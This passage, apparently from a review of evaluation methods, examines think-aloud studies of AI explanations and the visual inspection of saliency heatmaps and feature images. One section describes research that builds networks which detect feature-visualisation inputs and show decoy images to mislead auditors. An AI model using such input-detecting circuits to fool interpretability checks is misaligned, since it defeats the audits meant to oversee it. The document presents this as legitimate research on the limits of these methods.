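The main evidence is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which statistically combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. It compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same task silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. All forms of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

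Ericsson's theory predicted these results. He was testing it himself, but the contrast between thinking aloud and explaining would be hard to produce by accident.

Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, had 32 people break four-digit codes, half of them while thinking aloud, and interrupted them with sounds, flashing squares or both. Thinking aloud changed how many codes people broke and how long they took, and the size of these effects depended on the type of interruption. People who were thinking aloud were also slower to respond when interrupted. The effects did not depend on time pressure, which many researchers had expected to cause trouble.

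Visual tasks may be another exception. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues in which participants who thought aloud solved fewer spatial problems than silent participants, but just as many verbal ones. Putting an image into words may interfere with visual thinking, much as describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. However, Fox and colleagues still found no effect after they allowed for whether the tasks were mainly visual. Since heatmaps are pictures and hospital staff are constantly interrupted, a team studying either would benefit from including a silent group.

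### A protocol for an explanation study

The team could rerun the heatmap study as follows. The steps combine Ericsson and Simon's advice with details from later studies, and the prompt wording is only an example.

1. Give the doctors a decision to make. They see ten X-rays with heatmaps and say for each whether the patient has pneumonia and how confident they are. The team does not ask them to comment on the heatmap. A task with a right answer lets it compare what doctors say with how well they decide.

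2. Let them practise speaking on something else. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36. Hertzum and Holmegaard also had people count the windows in a friend's home, which is good preparation for heatmaps because they have to put a picture into words. The doctors then practise on one X-ray that the team will not analyse.

3. Read out the same prompt to everyone:

> Please say out loud everything that passes through your mind, from the moment the X-ray appears until you give your answer. You don't need to explain anything or speak in full sentences. Talk as if you were alone. If you go quiet for a while, I'll remind you to keep talking.

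4. Fix a rule for silences. After 20 seconds without speech, the researcher says "please keep talking" and nothing else. If a doctor asks what red means, the researcher replies, "Do whatever you would do if I weren't here." The team logs every reminder, so that it can report how much prompting people needed.

5. Record the voice, the screen and the pointer on one clock. A remark such as "it's gone for that bit" is useless without the picture.

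6. Save the questions for the end. Once a doctor has finished all ten X-rays, the researcher can play back the recording, ask what she was thinking at certain points, and then ask what the colours mean. Hertzum reports a study in which users who gave their accounts after each task, instead of at the end of the session, worked more slowly and made more errors. The team codes these answers separately from the speech.

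7. Transcribe the recordings and check them. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people who asked chatbots about their health, both coders corrected the automatic transcripts while they watched the recordings. This is worth the trouble because speech-recognition software can turn silence into words such as "Thank you".

8. Have at least two people code the transcripts independently with a codebook. It needs a label for units in which the doctor never mentions the heatmap. Otherwise coders may count silence as understanding.

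Another group of doctors, assigned at random, would diagnose the same ten X-rays without being asked to think aloud. If their diagnoses differ much from those of the doctors who thought aloud, the team knows that its transcripts describe a slightly different activity from the one it meant to study.

If another team ran this protocol and got a different result, the doctors might have behaved differently, or the analysts might have interpreted similar behaviour differently. Each possibility needs separate evidence.

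### Whether the participants' behaviour repeats

The largest test comes from psychology. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24 online. Players must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, 4 × 6 = 24, 3 − 2 = 1, and 24 × 1 = 24.

The researchers asked 640 people to think aloud and gave the other 60 no instruction to speak. Everyone did ten problems, with up to three minutes for each. The speakers first did two practice problems, repeating them until they got them right. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether they were talking and reminded those who were too quiet.

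The speakers solved 49% of the problems, and the silent players solved 53% of the same problems. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). By a rough calculation from the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about eight percentage points.

The speakers were also significantly slower, averaging 125.1 seconds per problem against 117.7. Each problem ended after three minutes, so the speakers may have missed some solutions because they ran out of time, even if speaking didn't change how they reasoned.

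At most 96 speakers can be compared with the 60 silent players, because the silent players saw only three of the study's 20 sets of problems and 32 speakers had each set. The researchers also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 spoken attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game. They had no equivalent way to filter the silent players, so the two groups may have become less alike.

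Wurgaft and colleagues then tested whether speaking changed which problems were hard. They repeatedly drew two random groups of 30 speakers and correlated the groups' success rates across problems. The correlation averaged 0.83. The same comparison between speakers and silent players averaged 0.79, which was not significantly different.

The 0.79 correlation has to be compared with the 0.83 because only ten people in each group attempted any one problem. The success rates are therefore partly luck, and even two groups that did exactly the same thing would not match perfectly. A correlation of 0.79 is close to the highest anyone could expect. Thinking aloud slowed people down, but it does not seem to have changed which problems were difficult.

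The 0.83 is also evidence of replication, at least for this game, because different people who followed the same procedure found the same problems hard. Their spoken reasoning also overlapped, since players followed the same sequences of two or three operations much more often than a program that made random legal moves.

This result may not carry over well to explanations. It shows that speech can reveal repeatable behaviour when the task strongly constrains people, as the Game of 24 does with its one goal, four operations and rules that everybody understands. People can interpret a heatmap in many more ways, and doctors differ in their training and in how much they trust computers, so the remarks of one group of doctors may not resemble those of another as closely.

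### Whether the analysis repeats

To analyse so many recordings, Wurgaft and colleagues used software to transcribe them and a language model to turn each transcript into a diagram. Each point in the diagram is a set of numbers the player has left, and each line is an operation. If a player with 2, 3, 4 and 6 says "six fours are 24", the diagram gets a line from {2, 3, 4, 6} to {2, 3, 24}. If she says "can I make 12?", the model records 12 as a subgoal. Another program checked the arithmetic and sent mistakes back to the model up to five times.

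Two of the researchers also coded 50 recordings by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. They agreed with each other more closely than with any of the seven models they tried, though the difference was fairly small for the best models. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which coded all 4,947 usable recordings in under two hours for $74. They estimate that a person would have needed 816 hours.

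At least one finding depended on which model did the coding. According to Claude's diagrams, players solved 65% of the problems on which they set one subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none. With diagrams from DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the patterns involving subgoals were weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made more errors, so Claude's version may well be right. Still, the researchers could see that the finding was fragile only because they used more than one model.

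Even perfect coding is limited to what people said. Of the players who failed problems that require division, 47% never tried to divide, and the researchers suggest that not considering division was a main cause. But some of those players may have considered it and rejected it without saying so.

In the Game of 24, coders know what they are looking for, whereas usability evaluators usually watch recordings and list whatever they consider a problem. Different evaluators list different problems even when they watch the same people, which researchers call the evaluator effect. The evidence on its size comes from usability testing.

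Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Each evaluator also listed the ten problems they considered most severe, and no problem appeared on all four lists. Agreement was better for severe problems as a whole. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper, reports that 41% of these were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

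#### Any-two agreement

Such percentages depend on the number of evaluators. A fifth evaluator could only lower the share of the 93 problems that everyone had found. Researchers therefore usually report any-two agreement. For each pair of evaluators, they divide the number of problems that both found by the number that at least one found, then average the results over all pairs.

Suppose three people watch recordings of the heatmap study and list the misunderstandings they notice. Anna lists misunderstandings 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben lists 3, 4 and 5, and Carla lists 1, 4 and 6.

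| Pair | Found by both | Found by either | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Anna and Carla | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Ben and Carla | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The average is 0.33. Kappa would not work here because it requires the number of misunderstandings that neither person in a pair reported, which is unknown. The share of all known problems that each evaluator found would not work well either because, as Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, an evaluator who works alone always finds 100% of the known problems.

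Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found any-two agreement between evaluators from 5% to 65%. This range covers think-aloud studies, heuristic evaluation and cognitive walkthrough, though it is often quoted as if it described think-aloud studies alone. In the latter two methods, evaluators inspect the product themselves instead of watching users. None of the three methods was consistently better than the others. The effect appeared among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both simple and complex systems.

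Sauro later collected 33 results, again for several methods, with a median of 27%. The lowest came from a study in which four teams each tested a calendar program in their own way. Only one of the 162 problems they reported was on all four lists. When evaluators watched the same participants, the median rose to 59%.

That 59% is probably too high. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added two more results in *Is What You See What You Get?* and put the average at 48%. Part of the drop seems to come from comparing a median with a mean, since the mean of the earlier results was only a little above 50%. Of all the problems two people find in the same recordings, they can expect to have about half in common, and sometimes far fewer.

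#### Nineteen professionals

The two added results come from *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), which tested whether experience would solve the problem. Nineteen experienced usability professionals analysed recordings of five people using a website. Nine analysed moderated sessions, and ten analysed sessions in which users worked alone.

Sauro and colleagues report that professionals in the moderated group each reported, on average, 33% of all the problems their group found, compared with 32% in the unmoderated group. For problems that at least one person had called critical or serious, the figures were 50% and 40%. Any-two agreement was 31% in the moderated group and 30% in the unmoderated group.

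The professionals also disagreed about how serious the problems were. For 24% of the problems that several of them reported in the moderated sessions, and 30% in the unmoderated ones, one person called the problem critical and another called it minor. A client who hired only one of these professionals would have received a list that missed most of the problems the group found and ranked the rest in a debatable order.

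#### How problems are matched

To calculate agreement, evaluators must first decide when two descriptions refer to the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) argue that much of the evaluator effect depends on this decision. They had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% and appeared to improve when teams did the matching.

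Agreement can depend heavily on which descriptions are matched. Suppose we change the example so that Anna's number 2 is "thinks a deeper red means a sicker patient", Ben's number 5 is "confuses the colour with severity" and Carla's number 6 is "doesn't understand the scale". Treating these as one misunderstanding gives agreement of 3/4 for Anna and Ben, 3/4 for Anna and Carla, and 2/4 for Ben and Carla. The average doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, although nobody has noticed anything new. A broad description such as Carla's is easy to match with many others.

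Hornbæk and Frøkjær also found that the individuals, teams and experts arrived at evaluator effects of similar size but fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Two researchers could therefore both report 40% agreement and still differ about which problems more than one evaluator had confirmed. Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that there may be no correct matching, and that matching is better seen as a way to make sense of the problems.

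This is a good reason to distrust small differences between agreement figures, but matching can't explain all of the disagreement. Sauro and colleagues had four researchers list the problems in 16 videos of people thinking aloud while they looked for a flight. The researchers reported 119 issues. After merging duplicates, matching similar issues and removing those that weren't problems, 38 remained, and 18 of those had still been reported by only one researcher. Any-two agreement averaged 41%. With suggestions and stray observations included, it would have been about 36%.

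One researcher working alone would have reported between 14 and 26 of the 38 problems. Sauro and colleagues had deliberately not told the researchers what counted as a problem, and some listed things that had confused them personally but that no participant had mentioned. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame the evaluator effect in many earlier studies on similar vagueness about the goals of the test, the procedure and the definition of a problem. They think researchers can reduce the effect but not eliminate it, and recommend using several evaluators.

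Written definitions probably help coders agree. *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026) examined how people judge data in diagrams. The researchers developed a coding manual with rules for each code, double-coded the think-aloud transcripts, and reached a kappa of 0.80 before discussing disagreements. Kappa and any-two agreement are not comparable, and it is easier to decide whether a remark mentions part of a diagram than to spot a misunderstanding that nobody has described yet. Still, the results suggest a way to divide the work in a study of explanations. Several people can search some of the recordings independently, using any-two agreement as a sign of how much one person would miss. They can then combine their lists into a codebook, which two coders apply to the remaining recordings.

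Thinking aloud is still useful despite the evaluator effect. MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* reports that, in 153 videos of usability tests, evaluators found 36% to 50% more problems when participants thought aloud than when they worked silently.

### Think-aloud studies of AI explanations

Researchers who study AI explanations have taken up the method in several ways. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thought aloud as they decided how to treat patients with the help of various pieces of AI-generated information. The treatments included intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Three researchers coded each point at which a clinician did one of three things:

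- formed a hypothesis about the patient's condition, as in "he's probably dehydrated";
- expressed uncertainty about it, as in "I can't tell what his kidneys are doing";
- stated a plan, as in "I'd give him half a litre and look again".

The quoted remarks are invented. The researchers ended up with 544 coded thoughts. They had marked in the transcripts when each clinician used the AI information, so they could group the thoughts by patient and then look for patterns in how clinicians used it.

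These codes are well chosen because they record the clinicians' reasoning about the patient rather than their opinion of the AI. They can also show that a clinician changed her plan after reading a piece of information, but not that the information caused the change, since she might have thought of it anyway.

*CoAX* (2026) describes a study of the strategies people use to interpret explanations of a model's predictions. Participants thought aloud in two sessions of ten trials each. In each session they saw either no explanation, feature importance, or feature attribution. Both types of explanation show the role of each input in the prediction. The researchers then coded the transcripts without a fixed list of strategies, so the categories could come from what participants said.

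Each participant saw two of the three conditions. The researchers never put the no-explanation condition second, because participants might have carried over what they had learned from the explanations. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that participants who started without an explanation always had more practice by the time they saw one. The design suits the study's purpose of finding strategies, but it would be a weak test of whether explanations improve decisions.

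*Show me the evidence* (2026) includes a small think-aloud study of a fact-checking system that explains its verdicts. The five participants were aged 24 to 66, with backgrounds ranging from physics to translation. They were told to talk through their decisions and that the interviewer might ask why they did something, which makes this relaxed thinking aloud. This method should be good at revealing what confuses people, but the questions may have led participants to examine the system's evidence more carefully than they would have at home.

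In the nurse-scheduling study, where participants also thought aloud, the researchers could back up their main finding with questions that had right and wrong answers. Most studies of explanations lack such a check, so their results depend more on the analysts' judgment. *PatchLens* (2026) provides some evidence of how much. It tested a tool that lets non-experts explore the inner workings of a model. Participants wrote their comments instead of speaking, and two coders independently applied 23 codes to 183 answers. They had to settle 107 of the answers by discussion. Their agreement (kappa) was 1.00 for a code about open-ended experimentation with the tool, but only 0.12 for another code. Kappa is unstable for rare codes, as *PatchLens* acknowledges, so neither extreme should be taken too literally. But readers who saw only the final percentages would not know that some codes were much less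 certain than others.

Analysts also decide when to stop recruiting participants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports interviews with nine people without AI training about how they interpreted AI explanations. The researchers stopped because later interviews added no substantively new patterns. Given the evaluator effect, another analyst might still have seen new patterns.

It is unclear whether anyone has replicated any of these studies of explanations. They are all recent, and Nava Tintarev told the Dagstuhl seminar that replications are rare in explainable AI, which suggests that these studies are unlikely to be replicated soon.

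A team that did repeat a think-aloud study would need more than a handful of participants. Suppose again that a misreading affects 20% of users, so a team with five participants has a 67% chance of seeing it. If two teams each study five people and their analysts miss nothing, both teams will see the misreading 45% of the time, and at least one will see it 89% of the time. Both teams would therefore find only about half of the misreadings this common that either team found, because they studied different people. With 15 participants each, they would share about 93%, and most of the remaining disagreement would have to come from the analysts or from differences in how the teams ran their studies.

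## Visual inspection of heatmaps and feature images

Most people who judge a heatmap are the researchers who made it, rather than participants in a study. Their visual inspection has also shaped the methods, whose designers often preferred whatever produced the cleaner picture.

The best-known criticism of visual inspection is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They compared heatmaps that several popular methods produced for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the network. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly like the outlines.

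This resemblance doesn't prove that the methods ignore the network, since a network might well rely on outlines. To find out, Adebayo and colleagues changed the network and checked whether the heatmaps changed too.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A neural network is a stack of layers, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The first test destroys the weights:

1. Make a heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
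2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make a heatmap of the same photograph.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, by eye and with measures of similarity. One of these, rank correlation, is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

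Fully scrambling a network erases everything it learned, so a heatmap that reflects this learning should look quite different by the end. Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact, and got similar results.

| Method | How it scores a part of the picture | Result when the weights were scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the network's output would change if the pixel changed slightly | The map changed |
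| Grad-CAM | A similar calculation for larger regions, made in a late layer of the network | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | The object stayed visible, but the signs changed |
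| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up over versions of the picture from blank to complete, then multiplied by the pixel's difference from blank | The object stayed visible, but the signs changed |

Gradient × input and integrated gradients can produce heatmaps that look similar for a trained network and a scrambled one. Their scores can be positive (evidence for the class) or negative (evidence against it), but many heatmaps show only the size of the score. Suppose a pixel in a white handwritten digit has the value 1, and a pixel in the black background has the value 0. The trained network might give the digit pixel a gradient of +0.4, and the scrambled network −0.3. Gradient × input then gives the digit pixel scores of +0.4 and −0.3, and the background pixel a score of 0 whatever its gradient. If the heatmap drops the signs, both networks seem to highlight the digit. In the experiment,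 viewers could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, while the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passes, but on one of their similarity measures its maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "boot", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. This network could only guess the labels of pictures it had not seen. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and integrated gradients still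 showed its shape. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if heatmaps of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that an analyst could mistake some of these maps for maps from a properly trained network. This is plausible, but they did not test it with analysts. The visual comparisons are their own impressions, supported by similarity measures that may not match what people notice.

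### The reply that the pictures were too easy

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of the weight-scrambling test depended partly on the pictures used. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to the same strokes. Similar heatmaps from the two networks would then both be correct. Photographs with one object in the middle may have the same problem.

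They therefore built tasks in which a trained network and a random one should produce different maps, and tested two methods on them, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

- In one task, half of the digits had lost their bottom half, and the network had to say whether a digit was complete. Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks.
- In another, some of the pictures had a rectangle or a circle added to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to say what had been added, each with 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.
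- In a third, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training, the maps highlighted the espresso. With a random network they highlighted both halves.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. The method is still not a good choice for ordinary photographs of one object, because its maps look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The two papers are compatible if we take each to be about how the method behaves on a particular kind of picture.

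Yona and Greenfeld's reply covers only two methods and only the scrambling of weights, and its evidence is example maps that they judged by eye, which is the practice under dispute. They accept that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. But they worry more broadly that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since the gradient and guided backpropagation both pass it when the task is suitable.

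As the espresso and the baboon show, an evaluator may be able to see that a heatmap is wrong when the picture contains two objects and only one of them matters.

### Stories about game-playing agents

Researchers tend to interpret heatmaps more elaborately when the model acts over time. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, such as points in a video game. Researchers often overlay a heatmap on each frame of the game and use it to explain what the agent is doing.

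Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, across 11 of the papers, that used heatmaps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 equated the highlighted area with what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) also included a proposed reason for the behaviour. Only three (7%) had further experimental evidence, and for one of those, it was just heatmaps from more runs of the game.

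Many of the readings were subjective, and some were not falsifiable. For example, one claim was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would refute this by showing that the agent had recognized the diver and shot at it anyway.

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for rewriting claims of this kind: a named set of things is highlighted, so the agent has learned a named representation, which results in a named behaviour. After watching many episodes, they wrote three such claims about agents they had trained on two Atari games, then tested the claims by changing the game itself. This was an improvement on blurring or masking pixels, as many heatmap methods do, because the game would never display a blurred patch.

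**Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. Heatmaps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel wherever it appears. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

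Heatmaps for an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, often highlight the score display as strongly as the player's figure. To test whether the agent uses the score to navigate, as a viewer might conclude, the researchers froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent did worse, to different degrees, and often died early, but the highlighting on the score barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one intervention.

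Heatmaps for Amidar seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, suggesting that the agent was watching nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting across the five enemies. Their claim that there was no correlation is slightly overstated, because one enemy had a correlation of −0.28, in the direction that viewers expected. But when they moved the enemies closer or further away, all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

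The enemy example shows how several people could look at the same heatmaps, agree about a pattern and be wrong. The other two are harder to interpret. In the tunnel test, the researchers measured the heatmap again, not where the agent sent the ball, so the result could mean that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general or that the heatmap shows its aim badly. In the score test, the agent did depend on the display somehow, so the highlighting had some meaning, but it could not show which changes to the score would hurt the agent's performance.

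Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps should be used for exploration rather than explanation. Their experiments cover only two games and one type of agent, but the advice fits the survey well, since nearly all of the 40 explanations went no further than exploration.

### Feature images that show the wrong thing

To make a feature image, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the feature responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the feature detects feathers.

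Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this conclusion is false. They began with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small circuit:

1. A classifier checks whether the network's input is a natural photograph or a picture of the sort that the image generator produces. This is easy, because the generator's pictures look artificial from the first step to the last, and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time.
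2. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of the feather unit and blocks the doughnut unit.
3. If the input comes from the generator, the circuit blocks the feather unit and passes on the response of the doughnut unit.

The output of this circuit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature image shows a doughnut. The researchers repeated the circuit throughout the network's last layer and could make the feature images show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

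They also found a way to do this without a classifier. Feature images usually make units respond far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that activate only at those higher levels. In one layer of a second network, all 512 feature images became nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

Somebody has to tamper with a network to get these results, and Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be realistic. Tampering would matter most if a company gave a network to an outside auditor who relied on feature images. For everyone else, the important question is whether ordinary networks also process feature images differently from photographs.

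To test this, they generated feature images for the units in the last layer of an unaltered network, where each unit stands for a known class, such as "cat". They then compared the activity that cat feature images and cat photographs produced in every earlier layer. They put the similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the feature images scored close to 0, meaning that the activity a cat feature image produced was about as similar to that of cat photographs as the activity from a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

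Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature images do not explain how networks process natural images. They also prove that, without strong assumptions about a network, knowing which inputs activate it most and least cannot guarantee good predictions of how it will respond to other inputs.

However, the proof covers every possible network, and a method without a guarantee for all of them can still work fairly well on the networks people build. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to explore but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence, such as natural photographs that activate the same unit. Testing whether feature images help people predict anything requires experiments with people.

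### Asking people to predict

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) replaced the question "does this look meaningful?" with a task that has a right answer. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs alongside reference images for one feature, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly. The participant had to choose which photograph also activated the feature strongly, and say how confident they were.

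In this forced-choice task, the participant has to pick one of the two. Someone who learns nothing from the reference images will be right half the time, so the baseline for guessing is 50%. The researchers tested participants with generated feature images, with natural photographs that activate the feature, and with no reference images.

Ten participants answered correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with generated images, 92% (±2) with photographs, and close to 50% without reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with generated images. Generated images therefore give people useful information, despite the results from Geirhos and colleagues, but ordinary photographs give them more. This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

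Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 participants. Under the same conditions, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with generated images. Photographs again did better, and accuracy with them barely changed, but the gap grew from 10 points to 19. The results make it fairly certain that photographs were better, but less certain by how much.

In the same experiments, people familiar with image networks did no better than people who were not. Hand-picked features that look especially clear gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage, but the hand-picked examples don't seem to have been highly unrepresentative.

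Participants' impressions were much less consistent. When asked how intuitive the generated images seemed as explanations of the features' responses to photographs, some found a given set intuitive and others did not, and the average rating was neutral. One could not have predicted from these ratings that participants would choose the right photograph four times out of five. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised themselves that participants had found it.

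They designed the task to be as easy as possible. Each trial paired a photograph that activated the feature very strongly with one that activated it very weakly, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve with typical photographs.

### Removing the informative images

A participant in this task can answer correctly without understanding the feature. For example, if the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the participant can choose the other by elimination. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the weakly activating images had played an important part in their decisions.

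In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination helps. They took a later version of the task, which another team had used to compare networks, and replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the feature, which give almost no information about what activates it. If the task measured only understanding, people's accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

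For the network ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For the network ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both figures are significantly above 50%, and they differ, so the actual baseline depends on the network.

Colin and colleagues find that subtracting each network's own baseline reverses which of two networks looks easier to interpret. With the informative images, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but these scores were about 23 points above baseline for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32.

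Instead of subtracting, we could reasonably divide each gain by the largest possible gain, as kappa does. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (56.9%), so the two networks are nearly equal by this measure. The safest conclusion is that the original three-point difference was too small to support a ranking.

Borowski and colleagues' main finding holds up better. In one condition, they showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which rules out the kind of elimination seen in the corn example. Photographs still did better than generated images, by 73% to 65%.

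Colin and colleagues designed two other tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out options. In one, people study images of a feature, then click where they expect it to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence. Across six networks and 377 participants who passed the attention and practice checks, confidence was a poor guide to performance. DINOv2, which researchers have held up as an example of interpretability, produced the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but the lowest scores for clicking in the right place and for agreement between people's descriptions.

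The clicks have a weakness, because the "right place" to click comes from a heatmap made by another explanation method. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against a second kind of heatmap. The scores fell for all six networks, but the networks' ranking stayed broadly the same.

### Blinded ratings of feature images

When there is no right answer to score against, evaluators need people's ratings. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used blinded ratings to test EnergyDPS, their own method for generating feature images. They compared it with two earlier methods, MACO and DiffExplainer, on 100 randomly chosen features of an image network.

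For each feature and method, a rater saw four generated images in a grid, without the name of the method or the number of the feature. The rater wrote a short description of what the four had in common and scored how clearly they showed it. A score of 1 meant that no shared concept was really visible, 2 a vague hint, 3 a reasonably visible concept and 4 a very clear one. Four people and two AI models, from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, followed the same instructions. These were their average scores:

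| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is good evidence that its images look clearer. They agreed on little else: Person 3 gave almost every MACO grid the lowest possible score, while Person 1 thought MACO was nearly as good as EnergyDPS. If the study had used only one of these two raters, it would have reported that EnergyDPS had either a huge advantage or almost none.

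The summary of the results gives average human scores of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these match the averages from only the first three raters. With the fourth included, the averages are about 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. EnergyDPS still scores much higher than the other two, but MACO now scores higher than DiffExplainer. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Zhou and colleagues published every rater's scores.

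The blinding may have been incomplete. MACO's images often have a grainy texture, while EnergyDPS uses an image generator trained on photographs, so someone who knew the methods could probably have told their images apart. The style of the images may also have influenced the scores directly, because people find realistic pictures easier to describe.

The study also left out natural photographs, the baseline that had beaten generated images in the forced-choice experiments. Zhou and colleagues show some beside the generated images in their examples, but the raters did not score them. The scores also measure only plausibility. The three methods activated the features about equally strongly, so the images had some relation to the network, but nobody tested whether a rater's description could predict which new photographs would activate the feature.

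### Twenty-one pairs out of thirty

A forced choice can also show whether people can see the difference between heatmaps from trained and scrambled networks, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test.

Suppose a team picks 30 photographs at random and makes two heatmaps of each, one with the trained network and one with the same network with its weights scrambled. The team shows a rater each pair side by side in random order and asks which heatmap came from the trained network. The rater is right for 21 of the 30 pairs.

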